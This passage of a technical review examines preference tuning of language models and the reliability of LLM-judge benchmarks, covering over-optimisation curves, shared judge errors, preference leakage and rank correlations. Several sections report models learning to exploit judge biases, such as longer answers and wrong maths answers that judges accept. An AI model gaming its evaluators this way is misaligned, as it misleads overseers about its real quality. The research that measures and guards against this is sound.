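where $\bar p_w$ and $\bar p_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the winning and losing answers. The winner reaches its target when it leads by $\gamma/\beta$. In the four original settings, that was between 0.12 and 0.8. In Li's study it was 5, so each token of the winning answer would have to be about 150 times as likely, on average, as each token of the losing one. Hardly any pair could reach that, and training would keep pushing on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

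Li replies that most practitioners use common settings, and that searching separately for 20 variants would take too much compute. Both points are true, but the study therefore shows only how the variants perform with little tuning, and it can't rule out that some would do better with more. Li considers that unlikely to change the conclusion, but ASFT gained 8.3 points from tuning $\beta$, which suggests otherwise. SimPO's last place at 1.5 billion parameters is particularly weak evidence against the method.

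In a smaller experiment, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) also found that IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently beat DPO at writing Amazon reviews, as measured by word overlap with real reviews.

### Credit for a gain and the quality of the answers

Retraining under equal conditions tests whether the new method caused the gain, but not whether the judge measures quality. If a method reliably added headings and lists that the judge scores higher, it would win with every seed and after any amount of tuning, but the gain would still come from formatting.

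A careful search for settings can make this worse, because researchers usually pick the settings that the judge scores highest. For the four-billion-parameter model in Mahadik and colleagues' study, scores on the chat benchmarks peaked at a learning rate of 0.0000004, while scores on seven automatically graded tests peaked at a rate five times as high. Two judges ranked the settings almost identically for all but the smallest model, so the choice didn't depend on which of them was used, though both may share a bias.

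In the SimPO paper, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of Llama 3 8B Instruct, but the model's GSM8K score fell from 68.7% to 49.8%. Meng and colleagues suspect that the training data, the settings or the format of the test prompts may partly explain the drop. Whatever the reason, comparing DPO with better-tuned rivals would not show whether the model had improved.

Li's study has the opposite weakness, because it measures correctness clearly but leaves doubt about how much of the result to credit to the methods. The maths experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues avoids both problems, at least for maths, because they tuned the methods and used questions with checkable answers. Preference tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average from 24% to between 31% and 33%, and no variant beat DPO. It is therefore reasonable to believe that preference tuning can produce a real improvement.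 It is also reasonable to doubt a paper's claim that its own variant produces a larger one, unless the older methods were tuned as carefully.

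## What happens when a model is trained against a judge over several rounds

Iterative preference optimisation makes a judge's errors harder to notice because the same errors can affect both the training labels and the final score. If the labeller and the benchmark judge both overrate a confident tone, each round of new preference pairs favours confident answers, and the benchmark score rises even if the answers are no better.

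A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let $q$ be an answer's quality, $e$ an error that the labeller and the benchmark judge share, and $u$ and $v$ the errors peculiar to each:

$$s_{\text{label}} = q + e + u, \qquad s_{\text{test}} = q + e + v$$

Suppose the parts are independent and normally distributed, with variances $V_q$, $V_e$, $V_u$ and $V_v$, and training selects answers whose label score is higher by $\Delta$. On average,

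$$\text{gain in quality} = \Delta\,\frac{V_q}{V_q+V_e+V_u}, \qquad \text{gain in test score} = \Delta\,\frac{V_q+V_e}{V_q+V_e+V_u}.$$

With $V_q$ = 1, $V_e$ = $V_u$ = 0.5 and $\Delta$ = 2, quality rises by 1 and the benchmark judge's score rises by 1.5, so a third of the measured gain comes from errors the judge shares with the labeller. If the judge shared none of the labeller's errors, its score would rise by 1.

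The labels also contain a lot of random error, because it is hard to choose between answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Landesberg did not train a model on these choices. Random mistakes would mostly slow training, because they push the model in different directions, while consistent mistakes push it the same way in every round.

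### Three methods, round by round

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model judge its own answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and on examples of judging. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each answer three scores out of 5, and the researchers used DPO to train it on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. They ran this cycle of answering, scoring and training twice.

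Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, used a separate labeller called PairRM, a small reward model trained on human preferences. Their method, SPPO, samples five answers to each prompt and estimates how often each would beat the current model's other answers. For the best and the worst of the five, it then minimises

$$\big(g(y) - \eta(\hat P(y) - \tfrac12)\big)^2,$$

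where $\hat P(y)$ is the answer's estimated win rate, $\eta$ is a constant and $g(y)$ is the same as in DPO's loss. Unlike DPO's loss, this one is pointwise: each answer has its own target, above zero if it usually wins and below zero if it usually loses.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extends the self-rewarding method by training the model's judgments as well as its answers. In the first two of four rounds, the model also compares pairs of its own judgments, and DPO trains it towards the ones it prefers. To limit answer length, the method picks the shortest of the top-scoring answers as the winner and the longest of the low-scoring ones as the loser.

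In each cell of this table, the first figure is the score before preference tuning and the others follow round by round. GPT-4 models judged AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, while GSM8K needs no judge:

| Method and model | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Average length in characters | MT-Bench | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding, Llama 2 70B | 9.9 → 15.4 → 20.4 | – | 1,092 → 1,552 → 2,552 | 6.78 → 7.01 → 7.25 | 60.3 → 59.3 → 57.7 |
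| SPPO, Mistral 7B | 14.7 → 23.5 → 27.6 → 31.0 | 17.1 → 24.8 → 26.9 → 28.5 | 1,676 → 1,855 → 2,019 → 2,163 | 7.51 → 7.21 → 7.49 → 7.59 | 41.9 → 43.8 → 44.4 → 42.7 |
| SPPO, Llama 3 8B | 22.6 → 31.7 → 36.0 → 39.9 | 22.9 → 31.7 → 35.2 → 38.8 | 1,899 → 1,962 → 2,021 → 2,066 | – | 75.9 → 75.4 → 75.1 → 74.9 |
| Meta-Rewarding, Llama 3 8B | 25.1 → 27.6 → 33.3 → 37.2 → 39.5 | 25.5 → 27.9 → 32.7 → 35.5 → 39.4 | 1,943 → 1,949 → 2,001 → 2,064 → 2,003 | 7.94 → 7.99 → 8.20 → 8.34 → 8.29 | – |

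By the rule of thumb for paired scores, a change must exceed roughly 2 to 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, depending on the win rate, and 0.3 to 0.4 on MT-Bench to stand out from sampling error. On AlpacaEval 2, all four runs have total gains well above this threshold, but the gains from single rounds are less certain. On Mistral, SPPO gains 2.1 length-controlled points in the second round and 1.6 in the third, and Meta-Rewarding gains about 2.5 points in its first round, with or without length control. On MT-Bench, no single round produces a clear change. Over all rounds, Self-Rewarding gains 0.47, which is just large enough, while Meta-Rewarding's 0.35 is borderline and SPPO's 0.08 is negligible.

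The Self-Rewarding model's answers more than doubled in length, and its AlpacaEval 2 results are not adjusted for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed. They also say that having the model label its own training data while GPT-4 scored the results calls for deeper analysis than they provided. On MT-Bench, the model gained 0.55 in writing, roleplay, extraction, science and humanities, but 0.34 in maths, coding and reasoning, where its starting scores were less than half as high.

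In Meta-Rewarding, the labeller itself changed. After one round, when the model compared two of its judgments that gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 97.7% of the time, up from 63.0%. The average score it gave rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to tell good answers apart. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 63.2% before the first round to 66.6% after the second, but was 63.0% after the fourth. Its agreement with GPT-4 Turbo, the model that judges AlpacaEval 2, rose from 51.5% to 57.4%. A labeller that moves towards the benchmark judge but not towards people would produce benchmark gains that may not reflect human preferences. This evidence is only suggestive, because the GPT-4 comparison used 170 pairs and the answers in the two comparisons came from different sources.

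### When the labeller's score rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation means training so hard on an imperfect measure that the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this using a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They treated its scores as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels, then used reinforcement learning to raise a language model's proxy score and tracked both its proxy and gold scores.

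The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. They found that the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}.$$

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly it wears off. The gold score peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With the invented values $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.4, it is 1.0 at $d$ = 1, peaks at about 1.8 near $d$ = 4.5, drops to 1.35 at $d$ = 8 and returns to zero near $d$ = 12. The proxy score rises steadily over the same range.

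Larger proxies and more labels led to higher gold scores. In these experiments, a penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early, with no further benefit. Gao and colleagues also show that independent, normally distributed errors, like those in the simple model above, can shrink a gain but can't cause a fall. A fall requires another cause, such as a proxy whose errors grow as the answers become less like those it was trained on.

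Training without a separate reward model does not prevent the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's win rates replace the gold score. Adding a length penalty to the loss changed the trade-off, but win rates still fell, so longer answers were not the whole cause. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge of quality, so its win rates may understate the decline.

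Wu and colleagues' experiments show a similar pattern in an ordinary tuning study. For comparison with SPPO, they trained the same Mistral model for three rounds with DPO and with IPO, the variant with a squared loss. PairRM labelled the pairs, and they also chose the training settings by PairRM's verdicts:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Average length in characters | GSM8K (%) | Average of six graded tests (%) |
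|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.1 → 23.8 → 24.2 → 22.3 | 1,676 → 1,723 → 2,028 → 2,189 | 41.9 → 40.3 → 40.0 → 32.3 | 65.7 → 65.6 → 65.4 → 64.5 |
| IPO | 17.1 → 23.8 → 21.1 → 20.1 | 1,676 → 1,693 → 2,660 → 2,760 | 41.9 → 43.8 → 39.2 → 37.5 | 65.7 → 66.5 → 64.7 → 64.7 |

PairRM preferred each round's model to the previous one with both methods. By the last round, it also preferred the IPO model to the SPPO model, which Wu and colleagues attribute to IPO exploiting PairRM's bias toward long answers. Length-controlled scores from GPT-4 Turbo peaked earlier, in the first or second round. DPO's GSM8K score fell by almost ten points, of which sampling error could explain only about 2.6.

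The fall in maths may have another cause. Preference tuning can weaken skills that the training prompts rarely exercise, even when every label is correct, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this "alignment tax" occurred here. Comparing only the first and last DPO models on AlpacaEval 2 would have shown a gain of five points but not the loss in maths.

Other studies also found that later rounds can do harm. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the length-controlled win rate fell in the third round, both for the paper's own method and for one in which an LLM judge labelled the pairs. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts in every round may have contributed. *S-SPPO* (2026), a successor to SPPO, reports that self-play without extra calibration often collapses rapidly. Its length-controlled win rate on Llama 3 8B is 41.0%, compared with 38.8% for SPPO,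 a difference within sampling error. It relies on the same three benchmarks.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Answers to open-ended prompts can't be scored exactly, so Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used GSM8K, where a program can check the final number. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them itself. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After each of two rounds, Zhou compared the judge's verdicts with the correct answers, which neither the model nor the judge saw.

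On the full test set, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%. Zhou also ran a control that differed only in taking its labels from the correct answers. Accuracy then rose by three points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy did not widen, so the problem came from the judge's labels and not from DPO.

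Zhou's diagnostic is the gap between the judge's pass rate $p$ and the true accuracy $a$:

$$p - a = (1-a)f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a$$

Here $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ is the share of right answers that it rejects. Before training, $a$ was 0.209, $f$ was 0.651 and $m$ was about 0.036, which gives a gap of 0.51. Training barely changed $a$ but raised $f$ above 0.9, and the gap grew to 0.74. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it must be small for a model that is nearly always right.

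A different judge did not solve the problem. Zhou had other models judge the same answers, without any further training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all agree | 44% | 55% |

The model had learned to make mistakes that look right to judges in general, not just to the one used in training. The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter on average, so length bias does not explain them. When Zhou used unanimous approval by the three judges as the training label, the problem got worse, and a fourth judge that took no part in the training accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. Even without such training, a fixed reply that ignores the question has scored highly on the standard judge-scored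 benchmarks.

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before it uses the model's. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the solution, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first, even with the model's answer still in view. The Qwen judge could solve 93% of these problems by itself, so its errors came from being led by the answer it was shown. In a further experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, which was accepted only if the two matched. With those verdicts as training labels, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers over two rounds and three seeds. The model's accuracy stayed flat because the better labels prevented false progress but didn't teach it new maths.

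Having the judge commit to its own answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answer is short enough to match. On programming problems, this helped the larger judges but made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters worse, since most of its solutions were wrong. Open-ended requests, such as one for a travel blog post, have no single answer, so the method doesn't apply to most of AlpacaEval or much of MT-Bench.

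Zhou also designed the main experiment to expose the problem, by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered, which kept accuracy near 20%. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was 84% and the gap after training was only about nine points. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the judge's scores were not inflated. A repeat with Gemma 3 12B showed the effect in three of five training runs. Training against a judge can therefore produce large false gains, particularly on questions that a model usually gets wrong, but it doesn't always.

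### Judges related to the labeller

A benchmark judge can share the labeller's errors even when it is a different model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the two are related. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

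The preference leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average of its win rates from both teachers. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that, so the score is 20%. The published figure averages this score over both students. For two evenly matched students, the score equals the difference, in percentage points, between the two judges' win rates.

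These are the scores for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between judge and teacher, or training method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, supervised fine-tuning | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Same series (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges) | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Older series (GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges) | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
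| Same model, DPO on its labels | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |

The DPO row is closest to preference tuning, because the students first learned from human-written answers and GPT-4o or Gemini only labelled pairs of answers for the next stage. The average of 5.2% is much lower than for supervised fine-tuning, which makes sense because a student that copies whole answers picks up more of the teacher's style than one that learns from a choice between two. But for evenly matched students, the choice of judge still moves the win rate by about five points, which is as large as the gains many tuning papers report. The AlpacaEval 2 part of the average is small enough to be chance.

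Li, Sun and colleagues had no human verdicts in this experiment, so the score shows that each judge favours its own student, not which judge is right. The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. Where it did appear, much of it seems to have come from style. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style cut the score between the Qwen students of GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. As with self-preference, a judge can favour familiar writing without identifying its source. Judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, although a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time.

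Many tuning papers have this overlap by accident. For example, GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval 2. The study covered a single round of DPO, so it doesn't show whether the bias grows when a related model supplies new labels in every round.

### Rounds that brought real improvement

Several iterative runs maintained or improved models' overall performance on tests that do not share a judge's errors. SPPO raised Llama 3 8B's average on six graded tests in every round, from 68.4% to 69.4%, 69.9% and 70.3%. More than half of that rise came from TruthfulQA, which rose from 51.7% to 58.0%. GSM8K fell by one point, which is within sampling error. On Mistral, the GSM8K score rose slightly with SPPO but collapsed with DPO, using the same labeller and prompts. Repeated training against an imperfect labeller therefore does not always damage a model, and the training method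 affects whether it does.

SPPO's AlpacaEval 2 gains are also more credible than most, because PairRM learned from human preferences and is not a GPT-4 model. Wu and colleagues add another argument against over-optimisation. When the final Mistral model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and PairRM picked one, the length-controlled win rate, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 28.5% to 32.1%. This is good evidence against a collapse at this stage, but both judges may reward the same superficial features, and picking from 16 answers is fairly mild selection.

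For Self-Rewarding, the independent evidence is mixed. Its MMLU score was 69.3% to 69.4% in every round, while its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 57.5% to 53.1%. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, with three raters per pair, the raters preferred the later models to a model without preference tuning by a growing margin. However, the raters were the paper's authors, and 50 prompts are too few to confirm a gain of a few points.

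Theory also suggests that fresh samples should help. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, show that DPO gets no signal about answers that never appear in its training pairs. As a model improves, its new samples include more good answers, which the next round can learn from. This explains why several rounds can beat one, but the analysis assumes that the labels follow the true quality of the answers, so it gives no assurance when the labeller makes consistent errors.

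An imperfect judge may also do no harm if its errors don't change which answer wins. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest example, a judge that adds the same amount to every score and so picks the same winners as a perfect judge. The paper also describes a real system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same. A steady score on an independent test shows that training did no damage on that test, but it doesn't show that the gain reported by the judge was real.

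### What to measure after each round

To separate real gains from shared errors, researchers need measurements with different weaknesses, taken on the starting model and again after every round. The cheapest is a score from a judge of another model family that had no part in labelling the data or choosing the settings. If the labeller's score keeps rising after this judge's score levels off, the extra rounds are probably just fitting the model to the labeller's preferences. Agreement between the two judges is weaker evidence, because judges from other families also accepted the wrong answers in Zhou's study.

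Human raters can catch some of the biases that LLM judges share, such as a preference for needless detail. Raters who did not build the model should compare each round's version with the starting model on the same prompts, without knowing which is which. A few hundred comparisons would reveal a large gain, but not a difference of two or three points. People can also be convinced by a wrong answer, so the third measurement is a set of graded tasks that a program can check. These tasks should include the skills that the tuning is reported to improve, since a stable MMLU score is weak evidence of writing ability.

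The prompts used to decide when to stop training should be separate from those used to report the result, and preferably the judges should be different too. Yuan and colleagues partly did this by using Claude 2 to choose when to stop within each round and GPT-4 to score the finished models. In Wu and colleagues' DPO run on Mistral, measurements after every round would have favoured stopping after the first. Over the next two rounds, the answers became 27% longer, the GSM8K score fell by eight points, and the length-controlled win rate ended lower than it was after round one.

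## Do judge rankings match human votes and graded tests?

The main evidence offered for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard is how closely their model rankings match those from visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena, a comparison that covers a few dozen models. A judge can disagree with people on many single answers and still produce a similar ranking, because errors that favour no particular model average out over hundreds of prompts.

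Chatbot Arena turns its votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Researchers usually compare its ranking with a benchmark's by Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

Dubois and colleagues report that adjusting for length raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Li and colleagues obtained Arena-Hard's best-known figure, a correlation of 98.6%, after adjusting both the judge's scores and the human votes for style and limiting the votes to hard English prompts. With unadjusted scores and all English votes, the correlation over 20 models was 0.93.

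*Auto-Arena* (2024) and Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, repeated the comparison with other models and mostly found weaker correlations:

| Comparison | Models | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 38 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | 20 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| *Auto-Arena* | 9 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
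| Liu and colleagues | 23 | 0.75 | 0.91 | – |

Liu and colleagues suggest that their stronger models made the task harder. They also used a version of the human ranking that adjusts votes for style, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The correlation also depends on which model is the judge. On Li and colleagues' 20 models, Arena-Hard's correlation was 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B.

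A newer comparison found weaker agreement with human votes. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranked models by a judge's verdicts against various baselines, such as o3-mini and GPT-4.1. The rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.48 with Chatbot Arena, so the judge and voters put about 74% of pairs of models in the same order. For Arena-Hard in 2024, the Kendall correlation was 0.80, or 90% of pairs. The choice of baseline explains little of the mismatch, because the same rankings had a correlation of 0.90 with the judge's ranking when it compared every model with every other.

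Some mismatches remain even when LLM judges and humans compare answers to the same prompts. Lee and colleagues gave LLM judges the same pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena visitors had voted on, and the raw verdicts sometimes put the six models in the wrong order. Correcting the win rates with human labels for a tenth of the data helped restore the right order.

### Why a high correlation says little about a small gain

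If a benchmark ranks 20 models but swaps first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list, it gets all ten of those neighbouring pairs wrong. Each model is still only one place from where it should be, so the rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 − (6 × 20)/7,980, or 0.985, which is almost exactly Arena-Hard's best-known figure. A tuning paper usually compares models that would be neighbours in such a list.

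Li and colleagues warn that MT-Bench's confidence intervals separated only 22.6% of model pairs, despite its correlation of 0.90. Arena-Hard's separated 87.4%. They add that separating models matters most when their quality is similar, as with checkpoints from one training run.

The size of the problem follows from the correlation itself. Suppose the models' win rates in human votes have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.95 with their benchmark win rates, which are equally spread out. The part of the human win rate that the benchmark leaves unexplained has a standard deviation of

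$$s\sqrt{1-r^2} = 20\sqrt{1-0.95^2} \approx 6.2 \text{ points.}$$

If two models' errors are independent, the unexplained difference between them is even larger, at 6.2 × √2 = 8.8 points. A model with a 20-point lead on the benchmark would then be the voters' favourite 98% of the time, but one with a three-point lead only 63%.

The errors in the judge's scores for two versions of one model probably overlap, and the shared part cancels when the scores are compared. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.8, a three-point lead would be right about 76% of the time. But we can't measure the overlap from a leaderboard of unrelated models, and it would be smaller if tuning added something only the judge likes.

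Correlations also shrink when the models are more alike, even if the benchmark is as accurate as before. Statisticians call this range restriction. If the spread of benchmark scores falls to a fraction $k$ of its original size, the new correlation is

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{\sqrt{1-r^2+k^2r^2}}.$$

If the correlation is 0.95 among models whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, it falls to 0.84 when the standard deviation is 10 points, 0.61 when it is 5 and 0.29 when it is 2.

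The scores that Liu and colleagues publish for their 23 models show a similar drop. Arena-Hard's correlation with the votes is 0.91 across all 23 models but 0.34 among the ten that voters ranked highest. Among those ten, the correlation for AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate is 0.16. The correlation also falls, from about 0.90 to 0.41, for IFEval, which uses a program instead of a judge to check whether answers obey precise instructions. Ten models are too few for a firm estimate, and the 95% interval for Arena-Hard's correlation among them runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. That uncertainty is a reason not to rely on the correlation for all 23 when comparing models that are close.

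Liu and colleagues also show that a benchmark can match human votes without grading the tested models' own answers. Their AlignEval has each model judge other models' answers and scores it by how often its verdicts agree with a strong judge's. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the strong judge, AlignEval has a correlation of 0.89 with Chatbot Arena, higher than AlpacaEval's. Models that write well also tend to judge well, so a good test of either skill ranks a mixed set of models in roughly the right order.

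Yet Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning a model to judge could raise its AlignEval score without improving what it writes. A high correlation across existing models does not guarantee that a score will correctly measure how training changes one of them.

### Votes on nine tuned versions of one model

A more relevant test would compare versions of a single model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected human votes on nine such versions, mainly to find out which offline tests of a reward model predict how well it works as a labeller. The tests became a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

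Frick and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena. Nine reward models each labelled the same answers. For each prompt, the answer a reward model ranked highest became the winner and a randomly chosen lower-ranked answer became the loser. The researchers ran DPO once on each set of labels, so the nine tuned models differed only in which reward model had labelled their training data. They put these models on Chatbot Arena with three untuned Llama models for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes.

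PPE has two main parts. One contains 16,038 earlier votes on answers from 20 well-known models, and tests whether a reward model picks the same answers as people and ranks the 20 models in the same order. The other contains questions with checkable answers, and tests whether the reward model prefers a right answer to a wrong one. In this table, the first two columns of results cover the harder prompts among the earlier votes:

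| Reward model that labelled the data | Single votes matched | Correlation with voters' ranking of 20 models | Right answer preferred | Arena score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 61% | 1189 |
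| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 61% | 1172 |

The model scored 1178 before this tuning. Voters clearly preferred the first four tuned versions to the original. ArmoRM's version was ahead by less than the margin of error, and the last four were slightly behind, also within the margin. The best version led by 38 points, which means it would win only about 55% of the time against the original.

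Across the nine rows, accuracy on single votes was the best predictor of the final Arena score, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation was 0.60 for preferring right answers and −0.05 for ranking the 20 models. Skywork's Gemma model ranked the 20 models better than any other labeller here, but it matched only 57% of single votes, and people did not prefer the model trained on its labels.

Frick and colleagues think that accuracy does better because it measures individual pairs of answers, which are what DPO trains on. A ranking averages over many pairs, and mistakes that cancel in the average can still be bad training labels. They also found that a labeller's performance in its weakest prompt categories predicted the votes better than its average did. They think this is because the model in training can exploit any area where the labeller is weak.

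In the blog post *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest that rank correlation may suit judges that rank models, while accuracy may suit those that label training data. With Arena-Hard's prompt, GPT-4o agreed with only 67.7% of individual human votes, but its ranking of 20 varied models still had a correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking. This supports using GPT-4o to rank those models, but measuring a tuning gain is harder because the answers are more alike.

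The experiment had only nine labellers, so the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.71 is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. It used only one starting model and one training method, and its labellers were reward models rather than prompted judges. It also validates labellers rather than benchmarks. Researchers could validate a benchmark in the same way by having a judge score the nine tuned models and checking whether its ranking matched the votes.

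### SOS-Bench and tests with known answers

Votes show what people like, but many tuning papers also suggest that tuning improves their models' world knowledge, instruction following or safety. To check such claims, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, short for "Substance Outweighs Style". It has 152,380 test items with known answers, grouped into those three areas.

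They compared models that they or others had fine-tuned on different public datasets, mainly versions of Llama 3 8B. Three of these then went through DPO on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the score before and after DPO:

| Fine-tuning data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
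| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

DPO raised the Arena-Hard score every time and more than doubled it twice. Knowledge scores fell by one to two points each time, which is more than sampling error would explain. The changes in instruction following were all within the margin of error. Safety scores improved, by five points for the Magpie model, so DPO brought some benefit that a program could verify. But the Arena-Hard scores alone would not show that the models had lost knowledge.

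The columns use different scales, so a gain of 23 points on Arena-Hard is not necessarily larger than a gain of 5 points on safety. A win rate against a fixed opponent can rise sharply when every answer improves a little. The UltraChat row is less certain than the others because a second table in the paper lists different scores for the same model: 4.4 instead of 9.2 on Arena-Hard before DPO, and 46.8 instead of 48.5 on safety after DPO.

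That second table compares five tuning methods on the UltraChat model. All five raised the Arena-Hard score to between 10.6 and 15.7, while the knowledge score rose or fell by less than two points. The judge can miss declines, most clearly with ORPO, which scored far above the untuned model on Arena-Hard but almost five points below it on safety.

Supervised fine-tuning affected the graded tests more than preference tuning. Feuer and colleagues found that larger datasets with more varied prompts were associated with better scores in all three groups, and that DPO improved instruction following and safety much less than fine-tuning did. Only Arena-Hard scores did not follow dataset size. Variety seemed to help even in specialised subjects. A model fine-tuned on 400,000 maths examples from the MetaMath dataset averaged 3.3 on maths tests, compared with 10.7 for one trained on Bagel, a general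 collection of four million examples.

This part of the study compares existing datasets, which differ in more than size and variety. One of the strongest general models, Llama 3 Instruct, had also been through Meta's own preference tuning. The results are good evidence that fine-tuning data matters a great deal, but they can't show exactly how much of the difference came from size and variety.

Feuer and colleagues also claim that judge preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of knowledge, safety and instruction following. Part of their evidence is a comparison of eight top-performing models, in which Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of graded tests. LiveBench and HELM had a correlation of 0.94 with each other, so the narrow range of models can't fully explain the low figures.

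"Do not correlate" is too strong a conclusion to draw from eight models, because the 95% interval for the 0.51 correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.9. *LiveBench* (2024) used a different set of models and found that its own scores had correlations of 0.88 with Arena-Hard and 0.91 with Chatbot Arena. It also noted that both GPT-4 models did substantially better on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, than on LiveBench. The scores before and after DPO are stronger evidence than either set of correlations, because they show measures moving in opposite directions when one model changes.

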